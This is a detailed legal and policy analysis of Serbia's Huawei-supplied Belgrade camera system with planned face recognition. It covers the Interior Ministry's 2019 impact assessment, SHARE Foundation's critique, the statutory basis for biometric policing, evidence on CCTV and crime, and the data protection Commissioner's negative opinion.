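# SHARE Foundation and the Serbian data protection commissioner's review of the Belgrade surveillance system

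## The Belgrade camera project and the duty to assess it

In September 2019 Serbia's Ministry of Interior (the Ministry), which runs the police, sent the national data protection authority an assessment of a new camera system for Belgrade. The Chinese technology company Huawei supplied the system, and the Ministry planned to equip it with face recognition. The authority, the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection (the Commissioner), is independent of the government and also oversees freedom of information. The Commissioner issued a negative opinion on the assessment, and another on a revised version in 2020.

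SHARE Foundation, a Belgrade non-profit that has worked on digital rights since 2012, asked the Ministry for documents before any assessment existed, and later analysed the first assessment with two partner organisations. SHARE also campaigns against face recognition in public places, which is a reason to check its legal claims against the statute.

### From the Huawei talks to the 2019 announcement

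The project was years old when it became controversial. SHARE Foundation's *New surveillance cameras in Belgrade*, a March 2019 article based on the Ministry's written answers, traces it to a 2009 agreement between Serbia and China on infrastructure cooperation. The Ministry and Huawei began discussing a project called "Safe Society" in 2011 and signed a memorandum of understanding in 2014. In 2017 they concluded a strategic partnership agreement on "safe city" systems. The government had consented to that agreement in 2016, according to the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy's *Analiza procene uticaja obrade na zaštitu podataka o ličnosti* (2019), written with SHARE and Partners for Democratic Change Serbia (the joint analysis).

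SHARE staff write in *Biometrics in Belgrade*, a 2021 study for the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, that the Ministry first announced the project publicly in December 2017. The interior minister, Nebojša Stefanović, set off the dispute at the end of January 2019, when he said that Belgrade would get 1,000 cameras at 800 locations within two years, with software to recognise faces and number plates. Patrol cars and police officers would gradually carry cameras too, and the network would spread to motorways and regional roads. BFPE, a Belgrade foundation, pointed out that Stefanović did not name the supplier. In February the police director, Vladimir Rebić, told state television that work on the face recognition function was in its final stage and that the police had already picked the sites for the fixed cameras after a broad analysis of events in the city, mainly crimes.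 By the end of July the minister was speaking of 2,000 cameras.

In February 2019, SHARE followed up on these statements by requesting the camera locations, the analysis that Rebić had mentioned, the procurement papers and a copy of any impact assessment. The Ministry replied on 7 March that it had classified all the procurement papers as confidential. It wrote that the locations and the analysis were not recorded in any document or other medium, and Serbia's freedom of information law covers only recorded information. On the impact assessment, it said that the new Law on Personal Data Protection (the Data Protection Law) did not yet apply and that a different statute, the Law on Records and Data Processing in Internal Affairs (the Records Law), governed the video data.

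The last of these answers was correct about the dates, since the Data Protection Law applied only from 21 August 2019. The answer about the locations is much harder to reconcile with Rebić's interview. Either the police had chosen hundreds of sites based on an unwritten analysis, or the answer was wrong. Civil society organisations then asked for the memorandum and the partnership agreement. The Ministry refused again, saying the requests lacked "precise descriptions" of the information sought.

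Huawei had disclosed more in a case study about Belgrade, which SHARE found on the company's website and described on 29 March in *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019). Huawei had begun with nine test cameras at five sites, including the Ministry's headquarters, a sports arena, a shopping centre and a police station. The test system performed number-plate recognition, behaviour analysis and face recognition, along with more routine functions such as video retrieval. Huawei then installed 100 high-definition cameras at more than 60 locations and rebuilt the police command and data centre. It gave the data retention period as one year and described nationwide coverage as the final goal.

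By the next morning the page had disappeared from the company's site, though SHARE had kept an archived copy. The case study was marketing, so its claims about solved crimes deserve little weight without other evidence. Its camera numbers are more credible, because the Ministry's own assessment later listed 106 cameras at 61 sites for the first phase. Huawei also reported a successful trial of face recognition, but this does not establish that the police were using it on the street.

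### Ordinary and smart video surveillance

Ordinary video surveillance only shows and records a scene, while smart video surveillance connects the camera to software that recognises faces, number plates, objects or behaviour. Much of the later argument depends on this distinction. The joint analysis treats the two as different kinds of data processing with very different risks, because a smart system collects far more data, including biometric data. Biometric data, such as a facial template, comes from the technical processing of bodily features and can identify a particular person. An officer looking for someone in ordinary footage has to watch it, but with face recognition could search the recordings of every connected camera for one face and so reconstruct a person's movements across the city.

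SHARE also worried about errors. Its 2019 report, *Living under the watchful eye*, cited research by the British campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that on average 95% of the matches in British police trials pointed to innocent people. The figure dates from 2018 and is a percentage of the matches, not of all the faces scanned, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of the software in Belgrade. It does show that a wide search can bring many innocent people to police attention.

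The Data Protection Law has no specific rules on video surveillance, and the omission was deliberate. SHARE Foundation notes that the Ministry of Justice had argued for leaving the subject out, saying that it belonged in a special law and that the EU's own regulation had no such provisions. By mid-2019 nobody had proposed the special law. The Belgrade system therefore fell under the Data Protection Law's general provisions. Of these, the duty to carry out an impact assessment was the one that could make the plans public before all the cameras were in place.

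### When the law requires an impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment is a document in which an organisation sets out how it plans to use personal data, what could go wrong for the people concerned and how it will prevent this. The Commissioner explains the procedure in its guidelines, *Смернице за израду процене утицаја обраде на заштиту података о личности* (2026). The duty falls on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process the data, which here is the Ministry. A controller may hire someone else to write the document but remains responsible for it. Huawei told CBS News, in *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse*, that it complies with all applicable laws, but this has no bearing on whether the Ministry had met its own duty.

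Under Article 54 of the Data Protection Law, a controller must carry out the assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to cause a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, especially where it uses new technologies. The article names three cases in which the duty always applies:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
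- large-scale processing of sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify people, or of data on criminal convictions;
- systematic monitoring of publicly accessible areas on a large scale.

A thousand street cameras fit the last description even without recognition software, and with face recognition they would also fit the second. The Commissioner must also publish a list of further cases that require an assessment. The first list, the *Одлука о листи врста радњи обраде података о личности*, dates from 19 June 2019. The deputy commissioner signed it because the previous Commissioner's term had ended in December 2018 and parliament had been slow to choose a successor. Its additions include new technologies that can analyse or predict people's behaviour, location or movements. The Ministry therefore could not plausibly argue that its plans did not require an assessment.

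Under the Commissioner's guidelines, a controller does not have to carry out an assessment for processing that began before the law applied, although it must keep taking suitable protective measures. The controller could therefore argue that the first 100 or so cameras, which were running before August 2019, needed no assessment for their existing use. The exception does not cover hundreds of new sites or functions that the police had not yet switched on. The guidelines also describe the assessment as a continuing process, which the controller has to repeat when new risks appear.

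### What a police assessment must contain

The Data Protection Law draws on two EU instruments, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Law Enforcement Directive. The GDPR covers most uses of personal data by companies and public bodies, while the directive covers the police and other authorities when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. In *Анализа прописа који уређују сектор безбедности из аспекта заштите података о личности*, a study of Serbian security legislation for the OSCE Mission to Serbia, the lawyers Nevena Ružić and Ana Toskić Cvetinović describe how the drafters alternated between provisions from the two texts. A SHARE staff member, writing in 2020 for the online forum about:intel, called the result a confusing mix. Readers of an article of the law have to work out, paragraph by paragraph, which rules bind the police.

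When the police process personal data for crime and public security purposes, they come under a special regime. Ružić and Toskić Cvetinović list its main differences from the general regime: only a statute, not consent or a contract, can be the legal basis for processing, and the police may process sensitive data only in exceptional cases. The general regime still applies when the interior ministry issues identity documents or buys equipment.

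Article 54 has a separate list of minimum contents for assessments under the special regime. The joint analysis divides it into four elements:

1. a comprehensive description of the planned processing;
2. an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people whose data the authority will process;
3. a description of the measures that the authority intends to take against those risks, including protective mechanisms;
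4. technical, organisational and staffing measures to protect the data and to provide evidence of compliance with the law, with regard to the rights and legitimate interests of the people concerned.

The Commissioner's guidelines combine the last two, so they list three, with the same content. A difference in translation matters more. The Serbian text requires a "comprehensive" description (*sveobuhvatan opis*), while an English version of the law requires only a "general" one. The Ministry had to meet the stricter Serbian wording.

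Article 54 does not include necessity and proportionality among the minimum contents of a police assessment. Other controllers, by contrast, must assess whether they need the measure for its purpose, whether a less intrusive one would do, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to people's rights. The police are still bound by these tests because, according to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung study, Articles 13 and 14 make their processing lawful only if it is necessary for their tasks and proportionate to its purpose. A police assessment that omits proportionality could therefore contain everything Article 54 lists even if the system it describes is unlawful.

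### Opinion or approval

SHARE staff have described the Commissioner's role in conflicting ways. *Biometrics in Belgrade* states twice that the assessment "must be approved" by the Commissioner, and concludes that without this approval the prerequisites for the processing did not exist. The essay for about:intel states both that the law obliges the controller to ask for the Commissioner's opinion and that the Commissioner "refused to approve" the Ministry's assessments. The joint analysis mentions only an opinion.

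The joint analysis is right that Article 55 of the Data Protection Law, which regulates the step after the assessment, does not provide for approval. Before a police authority starts processing that will create a new collection of data, it must ask for the Commissioner's opinion if the assessment indicates a high risk unless the authority takes measures to reduce it, or if the type of processing itself carries a high risk, particularly because of new technologies. In 2019 the Commissioner's list went further and required a request for an opinion after every assessment in the listed categories, so the Ministry could not avoid the request by judging its own safeguards sufficient.

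If the Commissioner considers that the plan could violate the law, particularly if the controller has not properly assessed or reduced the risk, it must deliver a written opinion within 60 days of receiving the request. It may take another 45 days in complex cases if it tells the controller why within the first 30 days. Time spent waiting for information the Commissioner has requested does not count. For the Ministry's submission of 23 September 2019, the ordinary deadline was 22 November. With the full extension and no pauses, the deadline would have been 6 January 2020.

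Article 55 requires the Commissioner to write to a controller only if the Commissioner sees a likely violation. A controller with a sound plan may therefore hear nothing, and the start of processing does not depend on a favourable answer. This suggests that Article 55 does not set up a system of approvals.

A negative opinion is also more than advice. Article 79, which sets out the Commissioner's powers, classes it as a formal warning, the mildest in a series of corrective measures. The Commissioner may inspect premises and equipment, order a controller to bring its processing into line with the law in a set way and by a set date, and restrict the processing temporarily or permanently, up to a ban. The Ministry could challenge such a decision in court within 30 days. A Commissioner who was ready to follow a negative opinion with a ban would have something close to a veto, which may be what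 SHARE's staff had in mind. But a ban requires a separate decision, and until the Commissioner makes it, the controller is under no order to stop.

This also changes why face recognition in Belgrade would be unlawful. If the law required the Commissioner's approval, the lack of that approval would make it unlawful. Under the statute, however, the processing itself has to be unlawful, for instance because no statute permits the police to collect biometric data in this way. The Commissioner can identify such a defect in a negative opinion, but the defect exists with or without that opinion, and a better-drafted assessment would not cure it.

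Article 95 sets modest penalties. Omitting a required assessment, or starting the processing without asking for a required opinion, is a misdemeanour, and the responsible official in a state body faces a fine of 5,000 to 150,000 dinars (at most about 1,300 euros). Going ahead after a negative opinion is not a separate offence under that article, so an official who did so would be liable only if the processing broke another rule, such as the limits on the use of biometric data.

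## What the Ministry's first assessment said and where SHARE found it deficient

SHARE Foundation, Partners for Democratic Change Serbia and the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request to the Commissioner. The Ministry had refused earlier requests for documents about the cameras, but the Commissioner, which also oversees freedom of information, received a copy of the assessment when the Ministry submitted it for an opinion on 23 September 2019. The three organisations wrote their analysis while the Commissioner was still preparing its opinion, and published it in November.

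The joint analysis checked the Ministry's document against the four elements that Article 54 requires of a police assessment, then examined the Ministry's legal basis, the research on cameras and crime, and practice abroad. Checking for the four elements was difficult because the Ministry had not organised its text around them. The joint analysis quotes only short passages of the assessment, so readers have to rely on its account for much of what the Ministry left out.

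### What the assessment disclosed

The Ministry described a project called "Video Surveillance in Traffic". In phase one it had installed 59 movable and 47 fixed high-resolution cameras at 61 locations. In phase two it would add cameras at more than 800 new locations over three years. The interior minister had spoken of two years, one of several discrepancies between officials' statements and the assessment.

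The plan for phase one went well beyond traffic, despite the project's name. The software would alert officers when someone left or moved an object, a crowd grew, someone entered a defined zone or something moved in the wrong direction. It would also count people and read number plates. Officers could search recordings by place, time, event, type of object, colour or direction of movement, and the system could condense the results into a short "video synopsis". One hypothetical example in the joint analysis is a search for everyone wearing a certain marking in Stari Grad, a municipality in central Belgrade, in the past seven days. Such a search needs no face recognition and could pick out people at a demonstration by a badge or a banner.

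Phase two would add automatic face recognition and connect the cameras to a digital map, so the police could follow a vehicle's route. The Ministry also planned to buy more licences for the analytical software and to give police stations across the municipalities access to the system. It listed number-plate recognition both as a function of phase one and as a possible addition in phase two, so it is unclear whether the police were already using it.

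### The four required elements

Article 54 demands a comprehensive description of the processing without defining "comprehensive". The three organisations took their standard from the Article 29 Working Party, the former advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities. Under its guidelines, a description should cover:

- the nature, scope, context and purpose of the processing;
- the types of data, their recipients and the retention period;
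- how the processing works;
- the equipment and staff involved.

These guidelines do not bind Serbia, and the Working Party wrote them for the GDPR rather than for police work. The assessment would probably fail a looser standard too, because the Ministry went through the project phase by phase without stating whether it was assessing only existing processing or planned processing as well.

The gaps matter most for face recognition. The Ministry did not specify whose biometric data the software would use or when the police would collect them. The software compares a face on camera with a stored set of faces, so the police can find only people in that set. The Ministry also issues identity cards, and a database of everyone who holds one would affect far more people than a list of a few hundred wanted suspects. The joint analysis lists other unanswered questions, including when officers would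 use face recognition, whether anyone could verify a match, and how long the police would keep the footage and the results of analysing it.

The three organisations considered the assessment of risks the weakest part of the document. On page 19 the Ministry argued that police recording in a public place is a legitimate police activity, so it violates no one's rights and poses no threat to privacy. The organisations replied that this contradicts the law, and they are right, since Article 54 treats large-scale monitoring of public areas as high-risk. A legitimate purpose may justify an intrusion into privacy, but the Ministry still had to assess how serious the intrusion was. On the same page, the Ministry acknowledged that the video analysis would include people who happened to be at the scene of an incident.

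The Ministry named only one risk, the "human factor", meaning error or misconduct by the people using the system. In 2011, for example, police camera footage of a couple having sex near the Belgrade Arena leaked onto the internet. The joint analysis accepts that this risk is real but considers others far more important, including risks to freedom of expression, peaceful protest and protection from discrimination. Even if every officer follows the rules, the software may match the wrong person, and people may stay away from a protest because they expect the police to identify them.

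Article 54 also requires a description of the measures against the risks. The organisations concluded that the Ministry had not dealt with this element at all, since it had not identified the main risks. For instance, requiring an officer to check every match before the police stop anyone would guard against misidentification, but the Ministry had no reason to propose such a rule if it did not recognise that risk.

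The joint analysis calls the section on technical, organisational and staffing measures the most detailed and satisfactory part of the assessment. The Ministry stored and analysed the footage in a data centre at the Belgrade police command, on an isolated network with no internet connection. Technical staff could enter the system only from designated computers. Each user had a set level of permission, the system logged their activity, and an alarm would go off if anyone tried to get around the procedure. Huawei was developing encryption to protect the results of the footage analysis from alteration.

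Officers also watched live footage at three police stations, in Savski Venac, Stari Grad and Novi Beograd, but the Ministry did not explain how it secured the viewing rooms. It referred to two internal instructions for the rules on access but did not set out their contents. The Ministry had adopted them in May 2011, after the Arena leak, when it also announced that each user would need a personal smart card and that a separate server would record every access.

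New instructions were in preparation, with five levels of access:

1. basic users could watch live footage;
2. mid-level users could also view recordings;
3. higher-level users could copy recordings to external media;
4. analysts could run the advanced tools on request;
5. senior analysts could also define the requests and copy material.

Each unit would keep its own register of searches, results and copies, and its head would be responsible for the register's accuracy. This is a weak check on misconduct within a unit, because the head would be supervising the unit's own records. The measures as a whole protect the footage against intruders and unauthorised staff, but they do not limit what an authorised analyst may search for, and most of the risks of smart surveillance come from those searches.

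### Whether the Ministry had assessed smart surveillance

The three organisations' main conclusion from these gaps was that the Ministry had not yet assessed the impact of smart video surveillance at all. The assessment mentions the technology repeatedly, but the Ministry described it from a technical point of view and as part of its future plans. The Commissioner cannot evaluate the impact without also knowing whose data the police will process, what harm could result and how the police will prevent it.

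The joint analysis includes no reply from the Ministry. The Ministry could have argued that phase two had not begun, and promised a separate assessment before it switched on face recognition. That would be a reasonable answer to the charge that it had already broken the law on face recognition, because in September 2019 it still had time to comply.

However, the defence does not refute the organisations' conclusion. If the document covered only phase one, face recognition was still unassessed, as they claimed, and the Ministry could not later rely on the document to introduce it. The Ministry would also have put its effort into the wrong part of the project. The existing use of the first cameras may have been exempt because it predated the law, but the new sites and functions were not exempt, and the Ministry described those least well.

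Phase one also had smart functions of its own. It could search for people by appearance and detect crowds, which goes beyond showing and recording a scene. The Ministry did not assess the risks of these functions either, so its assessment was incomplete even on the narrowest reading of its scope.

### The evidence on cameras and crime

In 2017 the minister, Nebojša Stefanović, said that video surveillance greatly reduces crime, from robbery and pickpocketing to serious offences. In 2019 the police director, Vladimir Rebić, said that cameras "work miracles". The Ministry's assessment was more cautious but inconsistent. On page 16 the Ministry wrote, without giving a source, that British criminologists believe video surveillance can contribute significantly to crime prevention. On page 31 it wrote that the few studies in the field had produced inconsistent results that could not be compared.

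The joint analysis responds that researchers have carried out dozens of studies over forty years. It relies mainly on a 2019 review in the journal *Criminology & Public Policy* by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues, who combined 76 evaluations of cameras in public places. Of these, 34 came from the United Kingdom, 24 from the United States, and the rest from countries such as Canada, South Korea, Sweden and Poland.

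The evaluations compare how crime changed in areas with cameras and in areas without them. Piza and colleagues express the result as a relative effect size, where 1 means no difference and a higher number means crime changed more favourably in the areas with cameras. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the result is not statistically significant. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) reproduces many of the effect sizes. *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a research summary from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, converts the results into percentages. The table combines the two.

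| | Evaluations | Effect size (95% confidence interval) | Change in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime | 76 | 1.14 (1.07–1.22) | 13% decrease |
| Drug crime | 6 | 1.25 (1.01–1.55) | 20% decrease |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 (1.02–1.34) | 14% decrease |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 (1.02–1.32) | 14% decrease |
| Violent crime | 29 | 1.05 (0.95–1.16) | not significant |
| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 (1.05–2.39) | 37% decrease |
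| Residential areas | 16 | not given | 12% decrease |
| City and town centres | 33 | not given | not significant |
| Cameras with live monitoring | 54 | 1.17 (1.08–1.27) | 15% decrease |
| Cameras as the only measure | 36 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | not significant |
| Cameras with several other measures | 14 | 1.51 (1.22–1.88) | 34% decrease |

The percentages depend on the method of conversion, and Gaffney and colleagues put the overall decrease at 10.1%.

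The city-centre result is the most relevant to a network of street cameras in Belgrade, and it is less negative than it looks. The table uses the average effect across all the types of crime that each evaluation measured. In SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018), a trade-press article on an earlier report of the same 76 studies, Piza explained that the team also calculated an upper estimate from the largest effect in each study, which showed a 17% fall in city-centre crime. He warned that cameras would work there only where the maximum potential effect was achievable.

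The joint analysis correctly reports that cameras had most effect on property and drug crime and did not significantly reduce violence, and that they worked best in car parks and less well in city centres, housing estates, residential areas and public transport. It also cites a 2017 study by Gustav Alexandrie that found a decrease in crime of about a quarter on streets and in underground stations, which helps the Ministry's case.

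The critique of the Ministry's assessment gives no effect sizes from the 2019 review and omits its main finding, a significant overall decrease in crime. It also groups residential areas with the places where cameras worked less well, without mentioning that crime fell there too. These omissions are awkward because the critique accuses the Ministry of using research selectively. It also makes a smaller mistake, describing two earlier reviews, from 2002 and 2009, as studies of 22 and 44 locations, although each was a review of other people's evaluations.

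The accusation that the Ministry overestimated the benefits therefore holds for some of its claims. Nothing in the review supports "miracles" or a large effect on serious violence. The claim on page 16 that cameras can contribute significantly to prevention is defensible for vehicle and property crime, though the Ministry should have given a source. On page 31, the Ministry is wrong about the number of studies if it meant video surveillance in general, but right that the results vary. Gaffney and colleagues report that about 86% of the variation between the evaluations reflects real differences rather than chance, so an average across them is a poor forecast for any one city.

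The College of Policing rates the review's evidence on crime reduction as very strong, but Gaffney and colleagues rated the review "low" on a standard checklist, partly because Piza and colleagues had not assessed the risk of bias in the individual evaluations.

Neither side could settle the argument about face recognition with this research. The two summaries give no separate result for it, and the College's summary does not consider whether cameras help the police to detect crimes. Face recognition is mainly used to find and identify people, so it could help investigators even if it deterred nobody, but the Ministry would have needed other evidence to show that. For ordinary cameras, the review advises choosing places where they are likely to work, having staff watch them live and combining them with other measures. Gaffney and colleagues also summarise a study of 13 British camera projects,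 which found that unclear objectives and a lack of planning data led to poorly designed schemes. This makes it harder to excuse the Ministry for not producing the crime analysis that, according to Rebić, the police had used to choose the sites.

### Praise for the Ministry and the demand for suspension

The three organisations commended the Ministry for carrying out the assessment and sending it to the Commissioner in response to months of requests from experts, especially as it had finished the document within weeks of the new law taking effect. The Ministry had also given the public the first official details of a system known until then mainly from officials' contradictory remarks.

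They nevertheless concluded that the assessment met neither the formal nor the substantive requirements of the Data Protection Law, and that the Ministry should suspend the introduction of smart video surveillance until further notice. In a press release, the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy also called for a broad public debate on the need for the system, its effects and possible consequences. SHARE Foundation's English-language statement, *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade*, asks the Ministry and the Commissioner to start that debate together.

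The organisations also objected that the Ministry had cited countries that rely heavily on video surveillance and ignored a growing movement to ban or restrict it. Their examples include San Francisco and three other American cities that stopped their local authorities from using face recognition in 2019. The joint analysis notes that the evidence from Europe was more mixed. The High Court in Cardiff had found police use of face recognition lawful in September 2019, with an appeal pending, and Sweden's data protection authority had allowed the police to use it in criminal investigations.

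SHARE had already signed an international call for a moratorium on face recognition for mass surveillance in October 2019, as one of 89 organisations from 34 countries. A better assessment might therefore not have won its support. The demand in the joint analysis was narrower, and was based on the missing assessment rather than on opposition to the technology in principle. It covered smart surveillance but not the police's ordinary cameras. The organisations could not enforce it, and only the Commissioner could turn their objections into an official finding.

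## The legal basis for face recognition and the Commissioner's two opinions

Serbian police may process personal data only under a statute, and Article 13 of the Data Protection Law requires that statute to specify at least the aims of the processing, the data and the purposes. For sensitive data, including biometric data, Article 18 adds a duty to protect the rights of the people concerned. The dispute about face recognition was therefore largely about whether two earlier statutes, the Police Law of 2016 and the Records Law of 2018, gave the police the power to use it.

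### The Ministry's case

In its first assessment, the Ministry cited Articles 13 and 47 of the Records Law and Articles 11, 52 and 245 of the Police Law. Its strongest support is Article 13 of the Records Law. The first paragraph of that article lets the Ministry collect video and audio recordings with several kinds of equipment, including equipment for the "recognition and identification of persons". The second paragraph lists the permitted purposes, which include monitoring public gatherings, traffic safety and border control, as well as recognising, identifying and finding offenders and missing people from facial biometric data. The Serbian word translated here as "facial", *lice*, can also mean "person", but a facial template is biometric data on either reading.

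Article 47 of the same law lists what the Ministry may keep in its records of camera footage, including biometric data and national identification numbers. As a safeguard, it also requires every viewing and copy to be logged with the officer's name. Article 52 of the Police Law lets the police monitor and record public places for police work, in accordance with the rules on records. Article 11 only makes the Ministry responsible for building and running its information systems. The joint analysis does not discuss Article 245.

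The joint analysis reports which articles the Ministry cited, but not how the Ministry connected them. The most plausible connection is that Article 52 allows the police to film the street and refers to the Records Law for the details, and the Records Law provides for recognition equipment and biometric identification. Parliament very likely had something like face recognition in mind when it used these terms.

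Parliament passed the Records Law in March 2018, eight months before the Data Protection Law, which gave until the end of 2020 to bring other statutes into line with it. In their study for the OSCE Mission, Ružić and Toskić Cvetinović note that Serbia's constitution does not rank one statute above another. In late 2019 the Ministry could therefore also argue that the Records Law was still valid, even where it fell short of the newer law's standard.

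### What the two statutes leave out

The three organisations first objected that the Records Law, to which Article 52 of the Police Law refers, does not mention public places. Their more important argument was that the law's definition of video surveillance does not cover recognition. It defines video surveillance as an electronic system for monitoring and recording situations in a space and transmitting the camera signal to a set location. No Serbian statute defined smart video surveillance. The joint analysis argues that the Records Law's definition leaves out recognition deliberately, because Article 13 lists recognition equipment separately from recording equipment. On this reading, permission to use recording equipment does not extend to recognition equipment.

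This reading weakens the Ministry's case because of Article 52 of the Police Law, the only provision the Ministry cited that deals with public places. The article allows equipment for recording and photography, and its fourth paragraph mentions devices that recognise number plates, but it does not mention the recognition of persons. Parliament named one kind of recognition and left out the other, so it probably did not intend the article to cover both. The joint analysis gives this contrast little weight and treats the fourth paragraph as irrelevant to the project.

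That paragraph also weakens the organisations' suggestion that the project had no valid legal basis for collecting personal data, since both statutes mention number-plate recognition. The road traffic law gives further support for a legal basis, according to *Видео-надзор и заштита података о личности у Републици Србији* (2024) by Zlatko Petrović, an official in the Commissioner's office. The law allows the police to record traffic to document offences, and a 2014 rulebook provides for automatic number-plate recognition. The Ministry did not cite this law, even though the project was called "Video Surveillance in Traffic".

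Another of the organisations' arguments is weak. They infer from Article 13 of the Records Law, which refers to collecting video and audio recordings, that the police may use recognition equipment only to obtain recordings, not biometric data. But face recognition software works from ordinary recordings. As Nevena Ružić explains in *Технологија препознавања лица и права и слободе лица* (2024), an image becomes biometric data through technical processing, which can happen during filming or later. The article's second paragraph expressly provides for biometric identification, so the organisations overstate their case when they write that neither statute contains any legal basis for it.

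They are more convincing about the missing rules. No provision specifies which biometric data the police may collect, from whom, when, or with what equipment. The Records Law limits biometric searches to offenders and missing people. But to find one suspect in a crowd, the software has to scan everyone in it, and the law does not limit whose faces the software may scan or which stored faces it may compare them with.

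Even if Article 13 of the Data Protection Law requires a statute to specify only the data and not the people, as the Ministry could argue, the term "biometric data" hardly specifies the data, because it also includes fingerprints. Article 9 also obliges the police to distinguish clearly between suspects, convicted people, victims and others, so a database that mixed them would breach that duty.

Ružić and Toskić Cvetinović found similar faults in 2020. In their view, Article 13 of the Records Law lists possible purposes without specifying the purpose of any particular use, and Article 47 treats all camera footage as a single set of records although the police use it for different purposes. They also argue that the Records Law cannot authorize filming, because it regulates records whose purpose must come from the statutes on police powers. The Ministry's argument is therefore circular, because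 the Police Law relies on the Records Law for the rules, while the Records Law depends on a power granted elsewhere.

The organisations had the better case on face recognition. The end-of-2020 deadline is a fair answer to the complaint that the Records Law did not meet the newer standard, but it does not address the complaint that Article 52 never gave the police the power to use recognition equipment in public places. The Ministry's later attempts to obtain an explicit power also suggest that it doubted the existing one.

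### Conflicting retention periods

Article 52 of the Police Law requires the police to destroy within a year any data that they cannot use "in the proceedings", but does not specify which proceedings. Article 47 of the Records Law sets a minimum retention period of 30 days and allows up to five years if a review of the footage identifies people or events that call for action by the Ministry. The organisations took this difference as a sign that the two articles might not concern the same records.

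The conflict between the Police Law and the Records Law is narrower than the joint analysis suggests. The police could keep footage of an uneventful street for between 30 days and a year without breaking either law. A separate provision in Article 47, which the joint analysis leaves out, requires the Ministry to keep data needed for criminal, misdemeanour or disciplinary proceedings for five years after the proceedings end. The laws conflict when an officer identifies someone as worth investigating but no proceedings follow, because the Police Law then requires deletion within a year, while the Records Law allows five.

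Face recognition would make such cases more common, because a false match can also lead an officer to single someone out. Neither article sets a separate period for facial templates.

### The missing case for necessity

In their joint analysis, the organisations argued that a clear statutory power would not be enough, because the processing must also be necessary. They based this on Article 13 of the Data Protection Law and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 8, an interference with private life must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted necessity as a "pressing social need". The organisations accepted that public safety and crime prevention are legitimate aims, but found no evidence of such a need in the Ministry's assessment.

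The Ministry had not shown whether crime in Serbia was rising, which offences were most common, or how far cameras could prevent them. On page 16 it said instead that it had chosen systems in line with the latest trends in technology, following the example of many other countries. This did not show that Belgrade needed the system, and the Ministry had also not explained why less intrusive means would not be enough. The organisations suggested using cameras without face recognition, or fewer cameras, placed where there was evidence of a higher risk.

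They supported this with draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. These advise controllers to consider less intrusive means before using face recognition. They concern the GDPR, however, and the board's guidelines on police use of the technology came only in 2023.

The argument is strong because the Ministry had to justify the system and offered almost nothing. It shows only that the need was unproven. The Ministry might have justified a search for a missing child in one district on one day. A permanent system at more than 800 locations would require much more evidence, because nearly everyone it recorded would have nothing to do with any offence.

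### The comparison with South Wales

The organisations also accused the Ministry of a serious breach of transparency. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive does not list transparency among its principles for police data processing, but the joint analysis points out that Serbia's law does not exempt the police from this principle. Article 52 of the Police Law also requires the police to announce publicly that they intend to record a public place, unless the recording is covert surveillance under the criminal procedure code.

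The joint analysis contrasts the Belgrade system with South Wales Police's use of face recognition, which the English High Court upheld in 2019. According to the analysis, the court accepted this use because it was open, limited in time and for specific purposes, with considerable public involvement. The force had announced it in advance, including on social media, whereas in Belgrade civil society organisations could not even obtain the camera locations.

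The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in August 2020. It held that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also held that the force's impact assessment was deficient because it had assumed no breach of the right to private life.

The judgment does not bind Serbia, but the court applied the same Article 8. The court also rejected the claim that South Wales Police had used the technology disproportionately, so the force lost even though its use was limited and public. The comparison is therefore worse for the Serbian Ministry than the organisations could have known in 2019. Serbia's statutes left the same two matters open, and the Ministry also assumed in its assessment that police recording in public places violates no one's rights.

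### The first opinion, November 2019

According to Ružić, the Commissioner carried out an inspection after the minister's announcement and published the result on 22 March 2019. It found that the Ministry was not using face recognition and had neither a legal basis for it nor an impact assessment under the new Data Protection Law. The law did not yet apply, so the missing assessment was not a breach. The Ministry then prepared its assessment as a separate document, without proposing any change to the statutes.

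The Commissioner issued the first opinion on 12 November 2019, 50 days after the Ministry's submission and within the ordinary deadline. This account of the opinion relies on Ružić's short summary, which gives the main objections but little of the reasoning behind them. The table compares these objections with those in the joint analysis.

| | Joint analysis | Commissioner's opinion, as summarised by Ružić |
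|---|---|---|
| Scope | Unclear whether the Ministry was assessing existing or planned processing | The Ministry did not state which system or systems it was assessing |
| Territory | No objection | Unclear whether Belgrade or all of Serbia |
| Purpose | Unclear | Not stated |
| Legal basis | The cited articles do not permit biometric processing | Not stated |
| "Human factor" | A real risk, but others matter far more | A source of risk, not a risk |
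| Likelihood and severity of harm | No separate objection | Not described |
| Necessity | Not shown | Not mentioned |
| Research on cameras and crime | Used selectively | Not mentioned |
| Suspension of smart surveillance | Demanded | Not mentioned |

Both concluded that the assessment did not meet the law's requirements, and both criticised its unclear scope and its treatment of risk. The Commissioner's criticism of the treatment of risk was more technical and concerned the difference between a risk and its cause. An operator's mistake is a cause, and the risk is the harm it may do to someone, such as a wrongful arrest. A controller that confuses the two cannot estimate how likely or serious the harm would be, and so cannot choose suitable safeguards.

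The entry on the legal basis is puzzling because the Ministry had cited five articles. The Commissioner may have meant that the Ministry had not linked them to particular kinds of processing, or Ružić may have shortened a more detailed objection. The second explanation has some support, since Ružić and Toskić Cvetinović write in a footnote to their 2020 study that the Commissioner, in the opinions on the camera assessments, also pointed to the lack of adequate rules on police recording in public places. This is close to the organisations' argument.

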